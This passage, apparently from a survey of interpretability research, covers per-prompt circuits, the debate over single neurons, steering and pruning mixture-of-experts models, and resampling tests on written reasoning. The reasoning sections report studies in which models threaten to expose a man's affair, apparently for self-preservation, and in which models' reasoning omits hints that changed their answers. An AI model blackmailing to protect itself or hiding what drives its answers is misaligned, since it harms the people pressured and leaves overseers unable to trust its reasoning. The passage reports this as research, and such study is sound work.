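
If different prompts rely on different neurons, a single circuit may not explain the whole task. Wu and Barez look for a separate circuit for each prompt, made up of connections between heads and MLP blocks. In one example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gives the correct option in a medical question about leg pain a probability of 0.81, while the circuit alone gives it 0.56.

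Circuits for single prompts are harder to find than circuits for whole tasks. Wu and Barez allowed each circuit 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections. A circuit for the whole name task recovered about 65% of the model's performance, while circuits for individual prompts recovered less than half on average. They attribute the gap partly to noise in the gradients, which averages out over many prompts. The scores also treat each connection separately, although some connections matter only in combination.

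The problem was worse on harder questions. For astronomy questions, the standard method needed about 100,000 connections, or 26% of the total, to do better than a random selection. But Wu and Barez noticed that a circuit found with a paraphrase sometimes worked on the original prompt when the circuit found with the original did not. This suggests that the high count may not reflect how many connections the model really uses for one question.

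They therefore generated several candidate circuits for each question and kept the best. On questions from MMLU, a large set of exam questions, circuits with 1.3% of the connections recovered about 60% of performance on average. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, that is about 5,000 of 386,713 connections. The earlier attempt had failed largely because of the search, and a researcher who had stopped there would have greatly overestimated how widely the computation is spread across the model.

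A list of 5,000 connections is far from an explanation that a person can follow. It also covers only one question, and without further tests we can't say whether the same connections would matter for a similar one. A doctor may be able to learn from the circuit which parts of the model contributed to this diagnosis, but not whether the model will handle the next patient the same way.

### The argument over single neurons

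Researchers largely stopped analysing models one neuron at a time because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In a small language model, for example, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, disputed this view in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. A neuron can activate in a positive or a negative direction, and each direction counts as a "neuron pole". He estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. By this measure, a neuron that responds to one thing when positive and to something unrelated when negative has two clean poles.

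Cammarata argues that most apparent mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gradually acquires related meanings during training. One neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it combined unrelated things.

He also reinterprets a famous image-model neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's article *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he now thinks it detects V-shaped outlines, because it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. This description is testable, and it improves on "cats and cars" because it correctly covers images that the old one left out.

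The 90% figure is much less certain than these examples. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits behind the figure preliminary. The result depends on how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it, and on what he counts as one thing. His tools also make mistakes. They classified some activity of a neuron for the *Titanic* as unrelated to its main function because they used only the preceding text, but the neuron was often active just before the word "boat". Correcting this mistake made the neuron look more specialised, but a looser description could have the same effect without being more accurate.

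A comparison with older work has a similar problem. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started judged only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the same model. The margin of error for a sample that size is only about four percentage points. But both the tools and the standard of judgement have changed, so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from better tools. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, also warns that the figures of 1.7% and 90% are not directly comparable, although he considers the essay an important contribution.

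Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and he still thinks several of the essay's examples look like mixtures. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The disagreement is hard to settle, as the "do it yourself" neuron shows. Its meanings share a history, but someone who knew only that it detects "iy" would not predict its later uses.

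The method researchers use to look for a neuron's meanings can also affect how many they find. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system that breaks a neuron's activity into small conditions and groups them by meaning. For example, it can separate one neuron's activity into causation in context and the use of prepositions. A system designed to find groups may split a single job that has no obvious name, and someone looking for a common theme may find one that doesn't exist.

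Testing descriptions on new text would help, because an overly broad description would predict activity in too many places. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) test neuron descriptions this way in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay, and also compare neurons with random directions. This comparison matters because a method that found one clear job for most random directions would tell us nothing about neurons. They conclude that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely, though one of their examples, a neuron for Colorado, occasionally responds to tornadoes as well.

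The companion paper supports the claim of sparsity with a test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous post by inneratom-ai (2026), reports that keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts raised the prediction error by 2.9%. The post also reports how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same limit. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold because the larger model has so many more neurons. A full account of a single prediction therefore has to cover far more neurons in a larger model, though this doesn't contradict the claim that most neurons have one job.

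The low reuse that Li and Subramani found is also compatible with Cammarata's view. If neurons have narrow jobs, two addition problems with different numbers may well use different neurons. In that case, though, a list of clearly described neurons only partly explains the model's behaviour, because that behaviour depends on how the neurons combine. In an example from Nanda, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks.

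## Steering, rewriting and removing experts

Researchers intervene on trained mixture-of-experts models to find out whether the output would have been different with other experts, which routing records can't show. They steer the router by adding a number to an expert's score, rewrite an expert's output, or delete an expert.

Suppose experts A, B, C and D have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the router runs the top two:

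| Intervention | Experts that run | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | A and B | |
| Add 4 to D's score | D and A | whether running D changes the output as D's usual tokens would suggest |
| Rewrite A's output | A and B | whether later layers use what A adds |
| Delete A | B and C | whether the model can do without A |

After an expert is deleted, the model normally still uses the same number of active experts, as *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) describes, so another expert runs in its place. Deleting an expert therefore measures how much better it is than its replacement, not everything it contributes.

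### Experts with a single output direction

In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) tried all three interventions on a model with unusually simple experts. Each of its eight layers has 1,024 rank-one experts. A rank-one expert measures how much of one direction the token's vector contains, applies a non-linear function to that number and adds another direction to the residual stream, scaled by the result. The router, also unusual, places tokens and experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and picks the experts whose directions have the highest cosine similarity to the token's.

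Each expert adds only one direction, so the researchers could multiply it by the output matrix and list the words it promotes. One expert's list included "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier". The researchers call such experts "monosemantic by construction", but the design doesn't guarantee that each direction has only one meaning. Only about 15% of experts had top words from one clear category, and about 65% were moderately mixed.

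Steering the model by moving tokens towards an expert for temporal words raised the probability of those words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts, to about four times its original level. Steering towards a geographic expert had a smaller effect, with a median rise of 56% over 39 prompts. Moving a token changes its similarity to every expert in the layer, so we can't attribute the whole effect to the target expert.

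Blocking one geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23%, and rewriting its output lowered it by 46%. Blocking may have had less effect because another expert could take over. Blocking a random expert changed nothing, but this is a weak control because any one of the 1,024 experts is unlikely to be running. Blocking another expert that the router had selected would be a better control.

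Ternovtsii and Bilak also steered a version with an ordinary linear router. The probability of geographic words rose by 293%, compared with 107% for temporal words in the cosine model. Steering therefore works without cosine routing, whose main advantage is that researchers can read an expert's speciality from its position. The figures don't show which router is easier to steer, because they measure different categories of words. The control also changed only the router, not the experts. These models have only 76 to 84 million parameters, and an ordinary expert contains many neurons, so one list of words can't summarise its output.

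### Steering a larger model

In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) steered Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 experts in each of 48 layers. They relied on a finding in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) that single experts respond to unrelated concepts, while a token's path through the experts in successive layers has one meaning. For example, a colon takes one path in Python code and another in clock times.

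When Athmaram and colleagues forced a colon in code to take the expert path used for colons in clock times, the model wrote strings of digits where it would normally have named a data type. Digits rose from 9% of the text to 79%. When the colon took a path of random experts instead, digits made up 2%.

Topics were harder to steer, and six of the nine tested did not respond reliably. The researchers built a path from Chinese words about religion and applied it to neutral English prompts such as "Let me tell you about". This made English religious words about seven times as likely as on a random path, although their probability was still below 1%. The model can't simply have been repeating the words used to build the path, because those were in Chinese. A path for money also raised the probability of words about money, but the generated text contained no more of them than text generated with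 random experts.

Steering towards digits probably changes the text more than steering towards topic words, because each digit makes another digit more likely. Steering only the first four tokens raised the share of digits to 60%. Athmaram and colleagues suspect that topic words don't reinforce themselves in this way.

Steering also gave the target expert about 96% of the layer's weight, whereas the top expert normally has about 42%. With the religion experts' weight set close to that normal level, religious words were still 3.5 times as likely as without steering, though the margin of error was wide (1.4 to 9.8 times). At an equal share of one eighth, the effect disappeared. Random experts didn't make religious words more likely at any weight, so the choice of expert matters, but the largest effects depend on weights the model rarely uses.

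The experts that a router picks aren't always the most useful ones. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* compared the router's choices with other sets of the same number of experts, using the probability each set gave to the next token of a correct solution. The router chose well where the model was confident, but at uncertain tokens in hard problems the researchers consistently found better sets. Retraining only the last layer's router shifted results on competition maths.

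### Deleting half the experts

Developers delete experts to save memory, which also tests how many a model needs. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at the chip company Cerebras. It scores each expert by multiplying its routing weight by the length of its output vector, averaged over the tokens that the router sends to it. It then deletes the lowest-scoring experts in each layer. An expert that rarely runs can be kept if it contributes a lot when it runs.

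These are the scores out of 100 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, without any retraining:

| Task | All experts | 25% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 55.8 | 55.1 | 54.1 |
| Maths | 88.7 | 88.8 | 85.7 |
| Creative writing | 81.1 | 80.4 | 71.8 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 72.1 | 66.5 | 50.3 |

The rows describe more than one reduced model, because Lasby and colleagues used maths text to choose which experts to keep for the maths test, and stories for the writing test. When they used general web text instead, coding performance collapsed, in several models to zero. A model can therefore lose half its experts and still write code, but only if the right experts are kept. This is better evidence that experts differ in function than a routing record is.

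The rule for choosing which experts to delete matters too. In Qwen3-Coder-480B, deleting the half of the experts that ran least often cut the average coding score from 63.6 to 1.0. Using REAP to choose which half to delete gave a score of 61.9.

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) seem to contradict this in *From Observation to Intervention*. They tested four statistics, including how often an expert runs and how large its output is, in three smaller models. At each sampled token, they removed the active expert with the highest value and, separately, the one with the lowest. None of the statistics reliably predicted which removal would do more damage. They argue that pruning works because early layers are so redundant that most selection rules do little harm.

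They also removed up to seven of OLMoE's eight active experts, one layer at a time. This raised perplexity by less than 9% on average in the layers they tested among the first ten, and by 54% in the last layer. Damage can add up across layers, though, as it did in the Qwen3 model that Kim and colleagues cut to two active experts per layer.

Both findings can be true, because Engmann and colleagues compared experts that were already active at a token and removed them only there, while pruning removes an expert from every text, including the rare ones where it is important. The Engmann results are a good reason to doubt that a high score identifies an important expert for a particular token, but the collapse of Qwen3-Coder shows that the choice of selection rule matters when pruning removes half the experts.

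### Losing three experts out of 6,144

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that some models depend heavily on a handful of experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three of these "super experts", one in each of three early layers:

| Test | All experts | Three random experts removed | Three super experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, reasoning mode off | 89.6% | 89.8% | 42.4% |
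| MATH-500, reasoning mode on | 88.0% | 89.0% | 1.4% |
| AIME 2024, reasoning mode on | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0% |

Removing random experts from the same layers as the super experts also made almost no difference. DeepSeek-R1 has more than 15,000 experts, and removing its ten super experts cut its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 97.6% to 4.0%.

Su and colleagues traced these results to a general effect of the super experts on attention, not to a specific role in mathematics. At the first token of a text, super experts output extremely large values, which remain in the residual stream through nearly all later layers. Many attention heads then give most of their attention to that token, which researchers call an attention sink. A common explanation is that attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to collect puts its weight where it does little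 harm. Without the super experts, attention to the first token fell by about 90%, and the model often repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

This explains how a model can still work after losing many experts but not after losing these three. When an ordinary expert is missing, each token it would have processed goes to the next-best expert, and the other seven experts chosen for that token still run. A super expert has no good replacement, and heads throughout the network depend on the values it produces. Its large outputs should give it a high REAP score, but a rule based on frequency could delete it because its main effect comes from one token per text. That might be what went wrong in Qwen3-Coder, but researchers would have to check which experts were deleted.

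### Two experts for reasoning

Super experts affect everything the model does, including reasoning. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, looked for experts tied specifically to reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 generates a special marker before it starts reasoning in text, so they searched for experts that run much more often at this marker than elsewhere. They lowered an expert's score if it was also associated with the end of the reasoning or with the word "Alternatively", which often signals a change of approach.

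They then multiplied the weights of the top two experts by 64 whenever the router selected them. On the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 73.3% to 83.3%. When they applied the same multiplier to two random experts instead, accuracy was 66.7%.

The gain is three problems, and the researchers chose this setting from 45 combinations tested on the same 30 problems. The AIME 2025 result is more informative because they didn't use it to choose the setting. DeepSeek-R1 again solved three more problems, and Qwen3-235B, with its own pair of experts, solved two more. But with 30 problems, the standard error of an accuracy near 70% is about eight percentage points, so gains of this size could easily be due to chance. On science questions, the two experts made little difference. Accuracy fell slightly in physics, rose slightly in chemistry and stayed the same in biology.

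The random experts also match the two chosen experts only in number. DeepSeek-R1 runs 8 of 256 experts per layer, so an average expert runs for about 3% of tokens, and the multiplier has no effect the rest of the time. If the chosen experts run more often than the random ones, multiplying them changes the model more, whatever their function. Athmaram and colleagues included random experts matched for how often they run, and the same control would make this comparison fairer.

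A marker also captures only a narrow part of reasoning. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) selects experts associated with six kinds of behaviour labelled in the model's reasoning text, then tests how intervening on those experts changes the length and accuracy of the reasoning.

### Do experts divide a model by function?

If an expert or group of experts is a functional unit, removing it should damage one ability much more than others. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested this in Command A+, an open model with 218 billion parameters. Before removing any experts, they used routing records to choose 16 each for Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, maths, code and general reasoning. A group passed the test only if removing it harmed its own category more than removing 16 random experts did, and at least three times as much as it harmed any other category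 they compared.

Only the Arabic group clearly passed. Removing it raised perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49 and affected English much less. Four of the other groups mattered more to their own categories than random experts did, but they weren't selective enough once the researchers allowed for uncertainty. The maths group seemed selective when the researchers measured the probability of correct solutions, but removing it also lowered accuracy on general questions.

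The groups appear to use the same expert numbers in every layer, but expert 30 in one layer has no special connection to expert 30 in the next. The result therefore doesn't rule out more selective groups, which might appear if experts were chosen separately for each layer.

Selective effects are easier to find for single facts. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) uses questions that a model answers correctly in some languages and incorrectly in others to locate the experts each answer depends on. The model failed to answer more often after these experts were removed than after random ones were, by a margin of over 40% in GLM-4.5-Air and about 30% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the removed experts had been located for a different question, the margin over random removal was only 2 to 3%. This is a strong control because both sets of experts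 came from the same search.

However, a model's useful parts don't always correspond to whole experts. Zhou and colleagues pruned individual neurons across the experts of six models. With 75% of the neurons kept, the models retained 91 to 98% of their performance on average. In GLM-4.7-Flash, a version of this method scored about three points higher than REAP over eleven tasks, so some of the neurons worth keeping are evidently inside experts that REAP would delete.

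Herbst and colleagues call the expert a valid unit of analysis, which is reasonable if it means that some experts have effects we can describe and test. But an expert is only sometimes a functional unit. Super experts have a clear function, though not one tied to a subject, and the Arabic result involves a group of experts rather than one. Most experts are better understood as units of computation, because the router can often replace them and their effect depends on the weight they receive and on which other experts run. Results were also mixed in an early steering study, *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024), where a few hand-picked experts steered a GPT-2-style model towards topics such as climate change, but many others had no effect that the researchers could interpret.

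## Interventions on written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing generates each sentence from the text before it, so each sentence can affect everything after it. Researchers can test a sentence much as they test an attention head, by removing or replacing it and checking whether the answer changes. Most of these tests don't require access to the network's internals.

### Five tests of one sentence

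Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, describe a model working out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. That is wrong, because 6 is 110 in binary, so the leading digit needs only three bits. In sentence 13, the model started converting the number to decimal and then to binary, which led to the correct answer, 19. A researcher could test that sentence in several ways:

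| Test | What the researcher does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cut short | Force an immediate answer just before and just after the sentence | How the sentence changes the answer the model would give at once |
| Delete | Remove the sentence but keep the later text | Whether the model still needs it once the later text exists |
| Replace | Put another sentence in its place and let the model continue | How the model reacts to the new content |
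| Resample | Go back to just before the sentence and let the model continue many times | The total effect of the sentence, including everything it leads to |
| Suppress attention | Keep the text but stop later tokens from attending to the sentence | The direct effect on each later sentence |

Cutting the text short misses the importance of sentence 13, because at that point the model has chosen a method but hasn't done the calculation. Resampling avoids this problem by letting the model finish its reasoning every time. With resampling, expected accuracy fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and then rose sharply at sentence 13.

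### Importance from answer counts

To measure a sentence's importance, Bogdan and colleagues compare two sets of 100 runs. One set continues after the sentence, and the other goes back to just before it and lets the model write something else. In the second set, the model often writes nearly the same sentence again, which reveals little about what would happen without it. They therefore keep only the runs in which the new sentence has a different meaning, as judged by a separate model that measures similarity. The importance is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers:

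importance = Σₐ p′(a) ln [p′(a) / p(a)]

Here p(a) is the share of runs with the original sentence that end in answer a, and p′(a) is the share among runs with a different sentence. With invented counts for the binary problem, the calculation looks like this:

| Runs | Answer 19 | Answer 20 | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the original sentence | 80 | 20 | |
| 100 resampled from just before it | 58 | 42 | 0.13 |
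| The 40 of these with a different meaning | 10 | 30 | 0.70 |

The last figure is 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.80) + 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.20), or about −0.29 + 0.99 = 0.70. Without the filter, the 60 runs that repeated the original idea would have hidden most of the effect. A score of zero means the sentence doesn't change the answers. The score doesn't show whether the answers improve, so a sentence that causes an error can score as high as one that corrects an error. The estimate is unreliable when few runs (fewer than ten, for example) produce a sentence with a different meaning.

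### Plans matter more than calculations

Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. A language model labelled each sentence by its function, such as planning, recalling a fact or calculating.

Plans and expressions of uncertainty (including backtracking) had the highest importance on average. Calculations were the most common kind of sentence but mattered less. Forcing an immediate answer gave the opposite result, with calculations mattering most. Both results make sense if a plan largely determines the calculations that follow, since the model has the answer only after carrying them out. A smaller model based on Llama showed the same pattern. However, the main model solved the chosen problems 25 to 75% of the time. On a problem it always solves, hardly any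 sentence could change the answer.

The researchers then checked whether the network's attention singles out the same sentences. They identified "receiver heads", attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and also tried suppressing attention to one sentence at a time. They compared both measures with the resampled effect of each sentence on later ones, using rank correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none:

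| Compared with resampling | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Attention from receiver heads | 0.22 |
| Attention suppression, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| Attention suppression, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |

Bogdan and colleagues consider the suppression figures substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the two methods measure partly different effects. But the correlations are too low for one measure to replace another. For example, sentences in which the model checks its work receive a lot of attention from receiver heads but have little effect on the final answer. The attention scores also depend partly on a sentence's position in the text.

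### Why the effects don't add up

A ranking of sentences doesn't divide the credit for an answer among them. Suppose a text states an intermediate result twice, and the model answers correctly 90% of the time if at least one statement remains but only 30% of the time without both. Removing either statement alone has no effect, even though removing both lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points. If accuracy instead falls to 30% when either statement is missing, each removal lowers it by 60 points, and the two effects add up to twice the loss from removing both. Attention heads with backups cause the same problem.

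The model can also restate a removed idea a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resample repeatedly until an idea stays out of the text, and call the number of attempts its resilience. They then calculate importance only from runs in which the idea never returns. They tested this on a scenario in which models sometimes threaten to expose a man's affair, apparently to protect themselves. All kinds of sentence seemed about equally important under the ordinary measure, but under the stricter one, sentences that planned the blackmail seemed more important than the others.

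Backtracking, as in "Wait, let me check that", can correct an answer only if the earlier text contains an error that the model can find and fix. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that on tasks that reward step-by-step work, reasoning models recovered from detected errors two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-tuned models. On LogiQA2, a test that mainly rewards recognising patterns, the ordinary models recovered more often and were more accurate overall. When no errors were detected, both kinds of model reached 96 to 99% accuracy. A long solution may therefore succeed because the model backtracked at the right moment, and backtracking ten sentences earlier might have had no effect.

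### What happens after a wrong step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted errors to see whether a model would follow them. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model, had answered correctly in several steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Some corruptions changed a number, while others asserted a wrong option with confidence. The tests covered school maths (GSM8K), exam questions (MMLU) and a set of harder reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard):

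| Questions | Normal accuracy | Wrong answers after a corrupted step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |

They conclude that the written text constrains the answer more on tasks that the model finds harder. The same kinds of corruption did more damage on BIG-Bench Hard than on MMLU, so the type of error doesn't explain the difference. Continuations with wrong answers reused more of the inserted wording than those that ignored the corruption, which suggests that the corrupted steps contributed to the wrong answers, although a model can also get a hard question wrong without them.

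Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their analysis explains to task difficulty and 0.8% to the type of corruption. But their other figures suggest that the type can matter a great deal on some tasks. On multi-step arithmetic, changed numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases. Verbal errors did so in only 18.6 to 24.2% of cases on a group of three computational tasks that includes multi-step arithmetic.

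They go too far in calling written reasoning on easy tasks "decorative". Their evidence is that the model usually reaches the right answer despite the error, but the model still had the question and every step before the corrupted one, so it could redo the step. The test shows that the model could do without a single step, not that it could do without the whole text. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) also finds that only a few steps have much effect on the answer, but describes its method as approximate and unable to capture every causal path.

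It is also hard to tell whether the model ignored an error or corrected it. The language model that classified the continuations labelled between 4.0% and 89.2% of those that didn't follow the error as silently ignoring it, depending on its instructions. The share of wrong answers didn't depend on those instructions.

Another weakness of inserted errors is that the model might never have written them. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or copied from other texts had little effect on the model's final decision. When they resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and some eliminated the behaviour. A sentence the model wrote itself might therefore affect its decision even when inserting a similar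 one does not.

### How often models mention a hint

Written reasoning that affects the answer may still omit other influences on it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

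Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. He classified the reasoning texts in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on a hint that the text mentioned. In the other, a keyword search found the obvious mentions and a panel of three models judged the rest. These are the results for half of the models:

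| Model | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 by one method and seventh by the other, so small differences between models mean little. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 is about twice Anthropic's. His suggested explanations are that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition and that the model may have changed since Anthropic's test. The results show that omissions are common in some models, but the rates aren't fixed properties of those models.

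How often the reasoning mentioned a hint also depended on the kind of hint. Across all models, it mentioned a supposed earlier answer by the same model in 35.5% of cases and an answer key obtained without permission in 79.4%. The number of parameters active per token hardly predicted this rate.

Anyone who reads only the final answer will miss most of these mentions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 55.4% of them, and in both in another 32.4%. A final answer is often a short summary, so leaving out the hint isn't necessarily concealment. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also finds unmentioned biases and illogical shortcuts on ordinary prompts, without any hints.

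### Leaving something out and having no effect

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that these tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. No short text can list everything that influenced a large network. For some models, more than half of the texts that failed a hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. A larger budget for generating text raised the rate at which models mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings.

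Macar and colleagues tested directly whether a hint can influence a model's answer through reasoning text that doesn't mention it. They chose 40 questions for which a hint raised the chance of the hinted wrong answer by more than ten percentage points. For each question, they picked a reasoning text that led to this answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, together with the first few sentences of the text, and let it continue 100 times. The more of the text they included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence.

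These texts were incomplete but had a causal role, because they affected the answer even after the hint was removed. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall. The word "Wait", which often starts a correction, appeared 30% less often in the hinted texts. A test of single sentences could easily miss an influence spread across many small choices.

A model can also state a reason that has little effect. In the blackmail scenario, some texts contained sentences about the model's own survival. These were easy to remove, and removing them barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. Macar and colleagues conclude that the sentences were closer to justifications after the fact than to causes. Their conclusion is convincing for the sentences but less convincing for the motive, because the prompt stayed the same and a tendency towards self-preservation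 could still have influenced the model without appearing in the text.

### What reasoning training adds to a base model

A reasoning model usually starts as a base model that only predicts text and is then trained to reason at length. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the effect of this training by steering the base model. To choose which behaviours to steer, they used small sparse autoencoders to sort each model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. In an earlier paper, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), the behaviours were chosen by reading reasoning texts.

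For each category, they trained a vector that makes the base model behave in that way when added to its hidden state. The two models then ran side by side. When they agreed on the next token, the base model continued unaided. When they disagreed, the reasoning model's activations determined the category, and the researchers added the matching vector to the base model. The share recovered is the improvement from steering divided by the full difference between the two models. These are the results for four of the nine pairs on MATH-500:

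| Base model | Reasoning training | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | reinforcement learning | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

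Across three sets of maths problems, steering recovered an average of 76% for models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct answers. For models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the paper reports an average of 11%, but its results for the three sets average about 8.5%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation teaches it new ones.

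The fairest comparison is between the two 32-billion-parameter models, which share a base model and had similar gaps to close. The 95% for the smallest model is less impressive because it represents only nine percentage points. For the models trained by reinforcement learning, steering affected only about 5 to 12% of tokens, so it can't simply have supplied the answers. In the two pairs used for control tests, choosing the category at random reduced the share recovered from about 77% to between 20 and 28%, and random vectors made the base model perform worse.

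However, the base model reached these scores with help from the reasoning model, which read the same text throughout and determined where to steer, in which direction and, indirectly, how strongly. The result shows that the base model can do much of the work when a trained model guides it. The researchers acknowledge that the low figures for imitation could also mean they didn't find the right vectors. All the tests used maths.

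### Heads that appear during reasoning training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for attention heads that belong to a model's circuit only after reasoning training. When models learned from written solutions, many new heads joined and most of them stayed. With reinforcement learning, fewer joined at a time in the main experiments, and many dropped out again as the reward changed. Park and colleagues then switched off five to ten heads at a time in two models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. AMC, like AIME, is a maths competition:

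| Heads switched off | 1.5B model, AIME 2024 | 1.5B model, AMC | 7B model, AIME 2024 | 7B model, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| New heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Heads from the base model's circuit only | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |

These results are weak evidence that the new heads are responsible for reasoning. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the drop from 30.0 to 26.6 is a single problem, and the larger model solved four more problems without its new heads. In the smaller model, removing the old heads lowered the AMC score more than removing the new ones did.

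The way the researchers found the heads may partly explain this. They compared typical openings of the two models' answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and "To determine the", so the circuit they found could consist largely of heads that set the style of the opening. In a separate experiment, switching off about ten heads that had appeared while a model learned from written solutions brought its scores close to zero. But removing heads associated with trivia questions had the same effect on the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the table, so such a collapse may only show that the heads matter in general.

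Bogdan and colleagues used a better control for the receiver heads they identified, comparing them with random heads from the same layers. Switching off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads reduced accuracy from 64.1% to 27.7% when they chose receiver heads and to 37.3% when they chose random ones. With 256 heads, the difference was too small to be reliable. The sentences that received the most attention from receiver heads received 1.8 times as much in the reasoning model as in its base model. But they found no such difference for the Llama-based model, so reasoning training doesn't always strengthen this pattern.

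## Models trained or rebuilt with one part changed

Researchers can find out what a part adds to a model's abilities by training two models that differ only in that part and comparing their scores. Unlike ablation, this accounts for what the rest of the network can learn to do without the part.

Comparing two models' scores on the same task is straightforward, even when the task doesn't suit the other methods. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, doesn't use ablation or patching on the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, because the puzzles differ so much from one another that the results would be hard to interpret.

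The difficulty is making the comparison fair. Ideally, both models would have the same number of parameters, train on the same data and use the same amount of computation in training and for each answer. Changing a part usually changes at least one of these. Suppose we want to know what looping adds to a 12-layer model that runs every layer three times:

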